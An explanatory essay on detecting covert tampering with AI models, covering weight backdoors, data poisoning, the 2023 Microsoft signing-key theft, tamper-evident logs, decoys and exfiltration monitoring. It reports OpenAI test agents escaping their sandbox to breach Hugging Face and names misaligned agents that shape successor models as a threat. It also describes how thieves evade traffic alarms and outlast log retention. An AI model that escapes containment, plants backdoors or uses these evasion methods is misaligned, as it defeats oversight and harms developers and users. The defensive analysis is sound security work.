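# Detecting and tracing an intrusion into an AI system that leaves no evident trace

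## What an intruder can change in an AI system, and what a missing trace proves

Digital forensics is the collection and examination of computer data as evidence of what happened on a machine. It has only recently been extended to AI. *On Exploring the Sub-domain of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Forensics* (Edwards, McCullough and colleagues, 2022) uses the name "AI model forensics" for the search for evidence in a model's files, logs and past outputs after something has gone wrong. This work is difficult when an intruder changes something in an AI developer's systems and leaves no obvious sign of it. The developer may well know about the break-in, for example from an odd login, and still be unable to tell whether its next model is the one its engineers meant to train. Investigators then have to look for a change without knowing where it is or whether there is one, and decide what to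 believe if they find nothing.

### The parts an intruder can alter

A large language model learns from a large amount of text, called the training data. Training code adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts that text well. The weights hold what the model has learned and determine what it does. Because training takes so long, the code regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. When training ends, the developer loads a final checkpoint into the memory of its servers, where another program uses the weights to compute replies. The operator also supplies settings. The most important is the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message.

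An intruder with the right access can alter any of these. In data poisoning, an attacker adds chosen examples to the training set so that the model learns a behaviour the attacker wants. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes an attacker who gets poisoned examples through by replacing the filter that developers use to remove bad text with a less accurate one. Training code also gives attackers many ways to get in. In an interview published as *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who directs a research centre at the American think tank RAND, called the software that developers train with "shockingly insecure". He said that it has sprawling dependencies on outside code and that some of this software comes with a notice that it is not meant for secure environments.

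Checkpoints are files on disk, so an intruder can edit one or replace it with a compromised model trained elsewhere. Banerjee and Aarne call this replacement a model swap. A model file can also carry ordinary malware that runs when the model is loaded. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats such malware as a familiar problem for existing malware scanners and distinguishes it from tampering with the weights.

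Once a model is running, an intruder can change its replies without altering the stored file. Someone with access to the server can alter the output before it reaches the user, and the reply would still seem competent, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). A customer of an ordinary hosted service cannot even confirm which model answered. An intruder can also change the system prompt to include a phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* reports that the security firm Eclypsium altered weights in a server's memory. A model on the tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home.

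Security engineers would call all of these breaches of integrity, meaning that someone altered a thing without authorisation. After such a breach, investigators hope to find a trace, which is any record or physical effect from which they can infer what the intruder did. Edwards and colleagues give an invented example in which a hospital's software for deciding who needs surgery suddenly starts giving bad advice and several patients die. An investigator considers whether someone has replaced the model. A single line in the system log, showing the command that downloaded the replacement, might settle the question.

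Without such a line, the investigator has only the model and needs a trusted copy to compare it with, meaning a version known to predate the tampering. A second copy of a very large file is inconvenient to store and move, so people often compare hashes instead. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and in practice it changes whenever any bit of the file changes. An intruder who can rewrite the file may also be able to rewrite the hash stored next to it. Digital signatures guard against this. The publisher uses a private key to compute a value from the hash, and anyone can check that value with the matching public key, but nobody without the private key can produce a valid value for an altered file. A valid signature shows only that the file is the one the publisher signed, so a file tampered with before signing will still pass the check.

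### Why a silent change is hard to notice and to undo

In conventional software, a malicious change has to appear as an instruction, and a programmer who finds it can usually work out what it does. A model's parameters, or weights, can't be read this way. Edwards and colleagues observe that malicious behavior in an AI model can come from its weights rather than from the program's logic. They also note that a model file contains none of the code its makers wrote, which makes it hard to tie the file to an author.

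Testing a model's behaviour works badly against a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Microsoft notes that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, so a tester who does not know the trigger sees an ordinary model. The change that creates a backdoor can be very small. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* describes Lazarus, a technique from Microsoft Research that changes as few as ten neurons (single computing units in the network) and needs no retraining. The altered model passed all its evaluations but issued the attacker's command when the trigger appeared, and the trigger could be as ordinary as a date. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports another experiment, by Pillar Security and Fujitsu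 Research of Europe, in which the attackers changed about 0.02% of a model's parameters. The article also covers a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA, which states that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

Comparing a model's weights with a trusted copy may reveal a change that tests cannot. Microsoft's researchers say that legitimate further training tends to change many weights slightly, while an implant changes a few of them a lot. But this comparison needs a fixed reference. Banerjee and Aarne point out that weights change constantly during training, so there is no stable reference hash to check them against.

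The later a change is found, the further it may have spread. Developers make new products by fine-tuning finished models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples, and this does not reliably remove a backdoor. Microsoft cites experiments at Anthropic in which a range of safety training methods failed to remove one. Models can also pass on traits through the text they generate. In a post that preceded the report with Aarne, Banerjee recounts an experiment in which researchers prompted a model to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on those numbers, also came to prefer owls, though the numbers never mentioned them. The effect appeared only when both models shared the same base model, but a developer comes close to meeting that condition when it fine-tunes a model on text from an earlier version of the same model.

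Restoring an old file is therefore only the start of the repair. The developer has to date the tampering to identify the last clean checkpoint, and then deal with everything built since. RAND's *Model Manipulation*, a short guide to this kind of attack, lists the disruption of replacing and reverifying models as one consequence. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a worse case, set in 2028, in which a developer learns after nine months that its coding agent has been writing exploitable bugs into American software. Every system updated in those nine months is suspect.

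A thief who copies the weights leaves the original unchanged, so the developer's customers keep getting the right answers. The harm comes from the copy, which the thief can run elsewhere without monitoring and fine-tune to remove its safeguards. The theft gives the developer no reason to distrust its own next model. Theft also moves far more data than a small edit. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, and RAND (2024) says in *Securing AI Model Weights* that this size helps defenders because it makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. Editing ten neurons moves almost no data, while replacing the whole model moves as much as a theft, but inbound. So if an alarm for large outbound transfers stays silent, that can be good evidence that nobody stole the weights, but it is almost no evidence that nobody altered them.

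### What a clean result is worth

How much a check that finds no tampering should reassure investigators depends on its detection power, d, which is the probability that it would have revealed a given kind of tampering if that tampering had happened. Let p be the probability of tampering that investigators assign before running the check, based on whatever else they know, and assume that the check never raises a false alarm.

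There are two ways to get a clean result. Either someone tampered and the check missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or nobody tampered, which has probability 1 − p and always gives a clean result. The probability of tampering after a clean result is the share of the missed cases in the total:

P(tampering, given a clean result) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p = 5%, so that 50 of 1,000 developers in the same position have altered weights. A check with d = 0 finds none of the 50, so the probability that a developer with a clean result has altered weights stays at 5%. A check with d = 0.6 finds 30 of them, leaving 20 among 970 clean results, or about 2.1%. With d = 0.95, the expected number left is 2.5 among 952.5, or about 0.26%. Any developer with a clean result could truthfully announce that it had found no evidence of tampering, whichever check it had used, so the announcement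 means little unless the developer also states d.

A clean result multiplies the odds of tampering by 1 − d. If several checks fail independently, their factors multiply, so two checks with d = 0.6 lower the probability of tampering from 5% to about 0.8%. If the two checks miss exactly the same cases, the second adds nothing and the probability is 2.1%. The starting estimate of 5% may be far too low if investigators know that the intruder had permission to write to the checkpoint store. Starting from p = 30%, a clean result at d = 0.6 still leaves a probability of nearly 15%.

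A check's d depends on what the intruder changed. Banerjee and Aarne argue that crude damage to weights is easy to find, because weights set to zero are conspicuous and random noise sharply raises the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, above the values that developers routinely log with each checkpoint. Comparing losses should therefore have a high d for such damage, but its d is probably close to zero for a ten-neuron backdoor. The check also works only if developers run it, and Banerjee writes that he would not be surprised if they were moving so fast that they skipped it.

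Researchers who propose a new check do not always supply the number either. Microsoft suggested that AI agents could audit weights for edits like those of Lazarus, but Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that the proposal gave no operational detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He added that catching experimental modifications does not show that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it. This seems right, and it means that a d measured on backdoors that researchers planted themselves will tend to be too high for an adversary who has studied the scanner.

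### Who might do it, and why theft has come first

Any estimate of p depends on who would want to alter a model and be able to. Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the think tank IAPS, divide attacks on integrity into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes the model less capable, less reliable, or more costly to run. Subversion builds in behaviour that serves the attacker. They expect performance monitoring to catch most sabotage, although Banerjee acknowledges in a post that some attacks could harm real work without changing benchmark scores. They describe subversion as ranging from general political bias, through backdoors, to secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions to advance the interests of one person or group. They say evaluators can bring out a general political bias by asking enough political questions.

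They name four kinds of attacker.

| Attacker | Motive | Means | Restraint | Banerjee and Aarne's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation-states | Military or geopolitical advantage, espionage, sabotage | Unpublished software flaws, recruited insiders, compromised suppliers | Diplomatic cost, retaliation | Most likely |
| Insiders | Ideology, foreign recruitment, grievance; for executives, personal power | Legitimate access, knowledge of gaps in monitoring | Prosecution, though senior people can often override controls | Moderately likely |
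| Misaligned AI agents | Goals that emerged in training, such as shaping a successor model | Access that they have as coding assistants inside the company | Retraining or withdrawal from use | Probably not capable when the authors wrote; plausible soon |
| Terrorist organisations | A political agenda, damage to military systems | Crude poisoning of public data | Little money or skill, military retaliation | Moderately likely to try, less likely than a state to succeed |

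The table omits ordinary cybercriminals because altering a model makes little money compared with ransomware or stealing the weights. An insider's actions may all be authorised and fully recorded, which leaves the investigator with a trace that looks like ordinary work.

Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main route and rank direct editing of weights lower because they think it is easy to spot. Their examples of direct editing are crude ones, such as zeroing weights and adding noise. Lazarus does neither, and it weakens the case for ranking direct editing lower, at least for a developer that tests its models without comparing them with a trusted copy.

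Their larger complaint is that integrity gets too little attention. Outages cost companies money, so companies mostly protect availability without outside pressure. Confidentiality has RAND's 2024 study, with its threat model and graded security levels, but they know of no equivalent for integrity. RAND's researchers named integrity as important but limited their study to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights.

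RAND started with the weights partly because they concentrate everything that goes into making a model, from computing power to data and research. The study cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who has the weights can produce text for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), with no one monitoring the use. RAND also judged weights easier to protect than model architecture or training data, since an engineer can memorize an architecture and much training data comes from public sources. Banerjee and Aarne's own remark about cybercriminals supports this choice, since it implies that more people have a motive to steal a model than to alter one.

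This is a persuasive way to decide what to defend first, but it helps less once an intruder has been inside. Some of the protections also guard against tampering, but RAND favours one that restricts reading, an interface that lets staff use the weights without being able to copy them. An investigator would have to establish separately whether it also stops someone from writing to the weights.

### Whether it has happened

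As of November 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a case of an outside intruder covertly altering the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). The news that autumn was about demonstrations, and Microsoft said it had not seen the Lazarus technique used in real attacks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025, though it mentions other breaches at leading AI companies. RAND's study says that one leading model, arguably two, leaked irreversibly. Both statements can be true if not every leak counts as a theft.

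Banerjee and Aarne claim that attacks on integrity already occur in the wild. They say a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing malicious text in public code repositories. The support for this is weak. They cite an account that Pliny co-wrote, and an earlier post by Banerjee describes a different model, xAI's Grok 4. Its training data contained so many of Pliny's published jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its safety rules) that typing "!Pliny" was enough to make it drop them. Banerjee called that case unintentional and added that he knew of no evidence that Pliny had been secretly poisoning public repositories. In both versions, Pliny posted text publicly and didn't break into any system.

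The lack of confirmed cases is also a clean result, so the same arithmetic applies. A case becomes public only if the victim detects the alteration, establishes that somebody made it on purpose, and discloses it. If each step had a 50% chance, a figure chosen only for illustration, d for the public record would be 0.125, and a developer that started with an estimate of 5% could lower it to about 4.4%.

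The true chances could well be lower. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, intruders used a software company's update mechanism to get into more than 200 chosen organisations, including Microsoft and the security firm FireEye. Nevo estimates that they went undetected for about 14 months, even though these victims had better defences than most. He also says that companies often try to play down the effect of a breach and that what governments lose often remains classified. Banerjee suspects survivorship bias in the history of sabotage between states, because nobody hears about the most successful operations when the victim is embarrassed and the attacker has no reason to advertise. That argument can keep p from falling but can't raise it, since a secret attack leaves the same public record as one that never happened.

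## The 2023 theft of a Microsoft signing key, and the logs that could have explained it

In May and June 2023, hackers read the email of senior American officials by logging in with credentials they had forged using a signing key stolen from Microsoft. Microsoft never established how or when they got the key. The email service contained no AI model, but AI developers can learn from the case because it is probably the best-documented intrusion whose entry point investigators never found.

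The fullest account is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of government and private-sector experts, interviewed 20 organisations, and Microsoft cooperated fully. The review concludes that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, and details what investigators found and what they could not determine.

### How a customer noticed

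Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and the Board describes it as a Chinese espionage group active since about 2000. The group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and into 503 related personal accounts. Its victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Microsoft's own monitoring missed all of this. The State Department's security team saw odd activity on 15 June 2023, and the next day the team's own rule, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, raised several alerts. The rule used the MailItemsAccessed log, which tracks access to mailboxes. State's analysts had worked out which programs normally opened their mailboxes and how, and the rule flagged departures from that pattern. The rule had given false alarms before, and this activity could also have been normal. The analysts rated the activity a moderate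 event, but they investigated it and called Microsoft the same day.

Few other victims could have done this, because Microsoft supplied the log only with a premium licence. The Board also heard that the log is so large that few organisations analysed it in detail. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, later imitated the attack on a test account and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided creating entries in the log.

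A log reveals an intrusion only if the intruder's action creates a record, someone keeps the record, and someone recognises what it means. The log's detection power, d, is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded. For MailItemsAccessed, the probability of creating a record was close to 1, but the probability that a customer without the premium licence had the record was zero, so d was zero for that customer.

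Microsoft turned the log on for the other victims once it identified them, but it could not supply records it had never collected. The Commerce Department first heard from Microsoft that the intruders had taken its data on 21 June. Later audit logs put the first access at 6 June. The British victims also lacked the better logs, and British investigators could not verify what Microsoft told them about earlier activity.

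Some of the missing evidence was on a server that Storm-0558 had rented from an American company. US authorities used a legal order to get a copy of its disk, and the State Department found one more compromised account by analysing the copy.

### Why the intruder looked like an authorised user

When someone logs in to a service like Outlook, an identity system checks the password and any second factor, such as a code sent to a phone. It then issues a token, a short message that identifies the user, and signs it with a private key. The mail server checks the signature and opens the mailbox without requiring the password again.

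Anyone who holds the private key can therefore write a token in any user's name. The intruder doesn't need the victim's password or phone, so using the forged token leaves no record of failed logins.

The signing key Storm-0558 used dated from 2016, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. It should have worked only for consumer accounts. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how it also opened government mailboxes. In 2018 the company began publishing its consumer and enterprise keys in one place, which its mail system started using in 2022. The mail system's developers assumed that a software library checked whether a key matched the type of account it was signing for, but the library checked only that the signature was valid.

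A forged token leaves records that carry the victim's name, which misled the investigators at first. For ten days Microsoft assumed that the group had stolen credentials or compromised someone's device. Following Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre suspected that the group was taking tokens from phones and spent two days collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could. The group also sometimes used servers near its targets, which the Board believes was probably an attempt to blend in.

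Microsoft discovered the forgery when analysts saw that logins at the mail service did not match tokens in the identity system's logs, according to BTW Media's *Microsoft Storm-0558 and the signing key failure*. The mail service had accepted tokens that Microsoft had not issued. After Microsoft withdrew the key from legitimate use, any further attempt to sign with it had to come from the intruders, which helped Microsoft work out the extent of the intrusion.

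A provider can make this comparison automatically. According to the Board, Google gives each token a unique identifier when issuing it and records the identifier in a database, where its systems allow. A token whose identifier is missing from the database is a forgery, even if its signature is valid. The method does not work for outside services that rely on the provider's logins. Some providers also put private data into their tokens so that a forger who doesn't know about it will leave it out. The Board recommends this too but warns that an adversary may notice the data and copy it.

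Forging tokens with a stolen master key is rare. Infostart's *Erős jelszó?* (2026), a Hungarian report on Microsoft's figures for July 2025 to June 2026, says that attackers now mostly log in with valid access rather than break in. In 44.6% of cases they took over a session in which the user had already logged in, which bypasses the second factor. @IT's *攻撃者はEntra IDから本番Azureへどう到達した？* (2026) describes a group that persuaded employees to approve login requests and then used the cloud's normal administrative functions to copy data over several days. The group opened a database's firewall, took the data it wanted and then deleted the rule it had added. Microsoft's monitoring raised alerts because it combined signs of unusual behaviour from accounts, devices and cloud services.

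An AI developer has the same difficulty when an intruder uses an engineer's stolen account, since engineers write to the checkpoint store every day. The developer could make a comparison like Microsoft's by matching each new checkpoint with a training job that should have produced it. But an intruder who understands the company well enough could start a real job and alter what it does, and the two records would then match.

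### The search for the route

By the end of 27 June, Microsoft was highly confident that the group had forged tokens with a stolen key. It drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft. They ranged from an insider taking the key while it was being made to an adversary breaking the encryption with a quantum computer. The Board reports that, for each hypothesis, teams tried to prove that the theft had happened that way, that it could no longer happen that way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did. Nine months later the work was still going on, and Microsoft had found no evidence of a break-in to the signing system or of a malicious insider.

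Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks in 2020, and it believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised the device of an engineer there. Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate account, and the device connected to its network. Between April and August 2021, the group used that access to read internal documents, with a particular interest in identity systems. Microsoft knows of no other time that the group got into its network before 2023, so it suspects that the two intrusions are connected, but it has no direct evidence of a link.

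On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation built on that intrusion, with these steps:

1. In April 2021 the system that signed consumer tokens crashed and saved a crash dump, a copy of the program's memory at that moment.
2. The dump should have left out the key, but a race condition, meaning a fault that depends on the exact timing of events, let the key in.
3. Staff moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network.
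4. Software that scans for stray keys missed it.
5. Storm-0558 took over the engineer's account, which could reach the debugging environment, and copied the key.

Microsoft wrote that "due to log retention policies" it had no logs with specific evidence of the last step, the theft itself. It called this route the most probable one and said its technical investigation was complete.

Readers took Microsoft's account as a finding. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Steals Microsoft Signing Key, Spies on US Government* reported the leak into the crash dump as fact. Microsoft had no evidence of the copying, or that the key had ever been in a dump. The Stack's *Microsoft’s “top notch” China hack post-mortem was "troubling" speculation* later pointed out that Microsoft's caveat implied that it lacked evidence only of the copying.

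Microsoft told the Board in November 2023 that it had realised this soon after publication. It did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. In the correction, Microsoft said that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. It also said that the race condition affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the dump could contain the key. Microsoft had not prohibited moving dumps out of that environment, but doing so was not the standard procedure that the post had suggested it was.

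In the correction, Microsoft kept a "leading hypothesis" that operational errors let key material leave the signing environment and that the group reached it through the engineer's account. But the Board reports that Microsoft considered the crash-dump theory no more probable than the others. The two statements are consistent if the leading hypothesis covers any mistake that put the key within reach of that account, not only a crash dump. On this reading, Microsoft still suspects that the group got the key through the 2021 intrusion but does not know what the intruders found.

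Failing to find the dump is weak evidence against the original crash-dump theory. A dump from 2021 could have disappeared long before anyone looked for it, and Microsoft acknowledged that its investigation had exposed limitations in its scanning technology. For illustration, if investigators had given the theory a 40% chance of being true, and their search had a 30% chance of finding the dump in that case, finding nothing would lower the theory's probability only to about 32%.

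The missing access logs are not evidence for or against this version of events. Complete records from the debugging environment would have ruled it out if they showed that the engineer's account never touched a dump, and would have made it much stronger if they showed that the account had copied one. Microsoft could not run this test because the logs had expired, and a search of records that no longer exist has a d of zero.

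No better explanation appears to have become public by late 2026, and BTW Media still treats the route as unknown. According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft says it has moved all its keys for signing these tokens into isolated virtual machines or hardware security modules, which are devices built to use a key without releasing it, and now replaces the keys automatically. This is a sensible response because it does not depend on which of the 46 hypotheses was right.

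In July 2023 Microsoft noted that Storm-0558 had switched to other techniques after losing the key, which, as quoted in TechTarget's *Microsoft still investigating stolen MSA key from email attacks*, "indicates that the actor is not able to utilize or access any signing keys". The switch is fair evidence that the group had no second key that would open the same mailboxes straight away, but it doesn't settle what else the group took. A patient group might hold a key back, and the Board considered the possibility of other stolen keys and data unresolved.

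### How long to keep the records

Short log retention also left the start of the attack uncertain. Microsoft dated the first access to 15 May 2023, but the Board heard that it may have begun earlier, because the company's standard practice was to keep logs for 30 days. State raised the alarm on 16 June, 32 days after the supposed start, so Microsoft's date may partly reflect how far back its logs went. The date has some independent support, because the group set up the first outside server that investigators could identify at about the same time. The group may still have gained access earlier through a server that investigators never identified.

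The Board recommended that cloud providers log all access to signing keys and to the systems that hold them. It said providers should keep those logs for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires, and perhaps ten years for the most valuable kinds. Under that rule, Microsoft would have had records going back to 2016. For logs of access to customers' data, the Board proposed a default minimum of six months, at no extra charge. After the intrusion, Microsoft opened its detailed mail logs to ordinary customers and, BTW Media reports, raised its default retention for standard audit logs from 90 to 180 days. Microsoft has since introduced a centrally enforced retention period for security logs, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says that it is making progress in its Secure Future Initiative*.

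Six months of logs would probably have covered the theft of the emails, but not the theft of the key. The 180 days before the State Department's call go back only to mid-December 2022, more than a year after the engineer's account was compromised. In the SolarWinds attack, 180 days of logs would have missed roughly the first eight of the estimated 14 months before discovery.

An intruder who knows the retention period can steal what he needs and leave it unused until the records of his entry have expired. The Board's rule for signing keys addresses this by tying retention to the life of the key. Applied to AI, the rule would mean keeping the access records for a checkpoint as long as any model built from it is in use, plus some years. Those records would be much smaller than the checkpoints.

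### Logs that expose their own alteration

Keeping a log for ten years is little use if an intruder can edit it, and an intruder with administrative access often can. An append-only log is built so that anyone holding an earlier summary of it can detect whether an old entry has been deleted or rewritten. This kind of tamper-evident log would not by itself have solved the Microsoft case, because nothing in the Board's account suggests that Storm-0558 altered Microsoft's logs.

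The simplest version is a hash chain. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the first three entries and H the hash function. Each new hash covers the new entry together with the previous hash:

c₁ = H(e₁)

c₂ = H(c₁, e₂)

c₃ = H(c₂, e₃)

The last value, c₃, depends on every entry in the log. If an intruder changes e₁, then c₁, c₂ and c₃ all change. An intruder who controls the log server can recompute all three and leave an internally consistent chain. But if someone outside the company already holds the original c₃, the recomputed value will not match it.

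Checking a long chain is slow, though. To prove that one entry belongs to the log, the server has to send the material for recomputing every hash from that entry to the end. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimates that this takes about 800 megabytes for a randomly chosen entry in a log of 80 million, or 20 bytes for each of the 40 million entries that follow it on average. The design proposed in the paper needs a proof of 3 kilobytes.

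It arranges the hashes as a tree. With eight entries, the server first hashes each entry to get h₁ to h₈. It then hashes neighbours together in pairs, then pairs of pairs, until a single value remains:

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄), h₅₆ = H(h₅, h₆), h₇₈ = H(h₇, h₈)

h₁₋₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄), h₅₋₈ = H(h₅₆, h₇₈)

root = H(h₁₋₄, h₅₋₈)

The root is the summary, and the server signs it. Suppose an auditor with the root wants to check whether entry 3 is in the log. The server sends the entry and three hashes, h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₋₈. The auditor hashes the entry to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂ to get h₁₋₄, and combines that with h₅₋₈. If the result equals the root, entry 3 is in the log exactly as shown. This is an inclusion proof, which Crosby and Wallach call a membership proof.

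A proof for one entry needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Three hashes are enough for eight entries, and twenty are enough for 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, twenty hashes take 640 bytes, plus the entry itself.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log with a particular root. A server could pass that test after replacing the old log with a new one that has a different root. The auditor therefore needs a consistency proof as well, which shows that a newer log contains every entry of an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Crosby and Wallach call this an incremental proof and work through an example with three entries in the older log and seven in the newer one.

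The auditor holds both roots but none of the entries. The server sends the hashes h₁₂, h₃, h₄, h₅₆ and h₇. The auditor recomputes the older root from h₁₂ and h₃, with blanks for entries that did not yet exist, and the newer root from all five hashes, with a blank for the missing eighth entry. If both results match the roots the auditor holds, the two logs share h₁₂ and h₃. Since nobody can find different entries that give the same hashes, the first three entries must be the same in both logs. The auditor can then discard the older root.

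The scheme is practical. A prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core in 2009, and 10,500 when other machines did the signing. The scheme also lets a company delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. Nordberg (2014) noted in *Auditable logs?* that Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses trees of this kind.

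A tamper-evident log protects a record only after it has entered the log. If nobody turned on logging for a system, or an intruder disabled it first, there is no entry to protect and every proof will still succeed. The proofs also don't show whether an entry is true. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious machine could insert "garbage", which their scheme would preserve unchanged. A tamper-evident log of mailbox access would have recorded Storm-0558's logins under the victims' names, and its proofs would have shown only that nobody had altered those entries.

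The scheme also depends on an outside party holding earlier roots. Otherwise, an intruder who controls the log server can rebuild the whole tree undetected. A compromised server might also show different histories to different auditors, so the auditors have to compare their roots, or the company has to publish each root publicly. Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible. If the outside party collects a root once an hour, an intruder who seizes the server can rewrite up to an hour of entries undetected, which may be enough to remove the record of his arrival. The proofs only reveal damage, so recovering lost entries requires a second copy stored elsewhere.

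In terms of d, the tree raises the chance that a record survives or that investigators learn someone removed it. It does not raise the chance that an action creates a record or that someone recognises it. A well-informed intruder will therefore leave the log alone and act through an account whose entries nobody will question.

### Catching an intruder who only reads

Copying a model's weights leaves the originals unchanged, as the theft of Microsoft's key did, so comparing file hashes cannot reveal the copying. Investigators can use access logs, if the company kept them, and two other sources of evidence.

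One is a decoy that no honest employee has a reason to touch, so it rarely raises false alarms. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* begins with fake credentials. A security engineer creates a username and password that belong to nobody, leaves them in a file where an intruder might look, and sets an alarm that goes off if anyone tries to use them. The decoy needs almost no maintenance and can sit unused for months. It also catches people who would pass an identity check, because the alarm goes off even if they are using a fully authorised account.

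NVIDIA applied the idea to model files. Many older AI tools save models in a Python format called Pickle, which can carry malware. NVIDIA's engineers used the same weakness to insert a small instruction into a copy of a model, which otherwise works as before. When someone loads the copy, the instruction makes their computer look up an internet address that exists only for that file. A monitoring service called Thinkst detects the lookup and sends an alert. In NVIDIA's example, a company puts the file in a private store under a tempting name such as "super_secret_model". Months later, the company receives an alert and learns that someone has got into the store.

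The alarm goes off only when someone loads the model on a machine with an internet connection, so a thief can copy the model or open it offline without causing an alert. NVIDIA itself recommends safer file formats over Pickle, and a Pickle decoy would look out of place at a company that has banned the format. Such a company could instead use a decoy in its normal format and have the storage system raise an alarm whenever anyone reads it.

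The reassurance a silent decoy gives depends on how the intruder chooses files. Suppose a store holds 20 models, one of them a decoy, and the intruder takes five at random and loads them all with an internet connection. The chance d that the decoy is triggered is then 25%. If the intruder takes and loads every model, d is 100%. But an insider, or someone who has learned the real model's name from internal messages, will take only that model, so d is zero. Such preparation is realistic, since Storm-0558 spent part of 2021 reading Microsoft's internal documents about identity systems.

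The other source is the record of traffic leaving the network. Equipment at the edge of a data centre can record the time, destination and size in bytes of each connection without storing the contents. This would not have helped with Microsoft's key, because a signing key is a few kilobytes at most, too small to stand out in ordinary traffic. Model weights are much larger: 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes (GB). Sending them out at 1 megabyte (MB) per second takes about 39 hours. A thief can send them faster, but that risks a visible spike in traffic, and a slower transfer means staying in the network for longer.

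| Speed of copying | Extra traffic per day | Time for 140 GB | Time for 1,000 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB per second | 864 GB | 3.9 hours | 28 hours |
| 1 MB per second | 86 GB | 39 hours | 11.6 days |
| 0.1 MB per second | 8.6 GB | 16 days | 116 days |
| 0.01 MB per second | 0.86 GB | 162 days | 3.2 years |

An alarm set at 50 GB a day to any unfamiliar destination would catch a thief copying at 1 MB per second but miss one at a tenth of that speed. A patient intruder who knows or guesses the threshold will stay below it. One who knows the company's habits may send the data somewhere the company regularly sends large files, such as a cloud provider, because the extra volume attracts less attention there.

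Copying slowly increases the thief's risk of being caught, because each extra day gives the developer's other checks another chance to expose him. If those checks together had a 1% chance of exposing him on any given day, a figure chosen only for illustration, he would run a 15% risk during a 16-day copy and about an 80% risk during a 162-day one. The developer can raise the risk further by limiting how fast data may leave the machines that hold the weights, which forces even an impatient thief to copy slowly.

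Slow copying also outlasts short-lived logs. At 0.1 MB per second, copying a 1,000 GB model takes 116 days. If the company keeps its traffic records for 30 days, it has evidence of about a quarter of the transfer when the copying finishes, and none a month later.

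## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach: rebuilding an intrusion from partial records

In July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download. Unlike the investigators of the Microsoft theft, who had too few records, Hugging Face's staff had more than they could read. Much of the useful evidence was encoded, and some was on another company's machine.

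Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the breach on 16 July. It attributed the breach to a system of AI agents, programs that use an AI model to work through a task in many steps, but Hugging Face did not know who had launched them or which model they used. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own. It had been running them through ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and they had escaped their isolated test environment. They entered Hugging Face's systems with leaked credentials and with datasets built to make its servers act in unintended ways.

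Many developers build on models they download from Hugging Face. They needed to know whether the agents had altered any.

### Reconstructing the sequence

Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July, and the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced its summary (Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. Their main source was a sandbox for running code that the agents had taken over at an outside provider and used as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this sandbox while fighting off the intrusion, then matched the commands in them with its own platform's logs.

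The IT company noze summarised the full timeline in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The summary lists 3,779 actions for 9 July, when the agents were still setting up their base, and 1,135 for the next day. The number rose to 7,677, or 44% of the total, on Saturday 11 July, then fell to 3,892 on Sunday and 1,130 on Monday, when Hugging Face cut the agents off.

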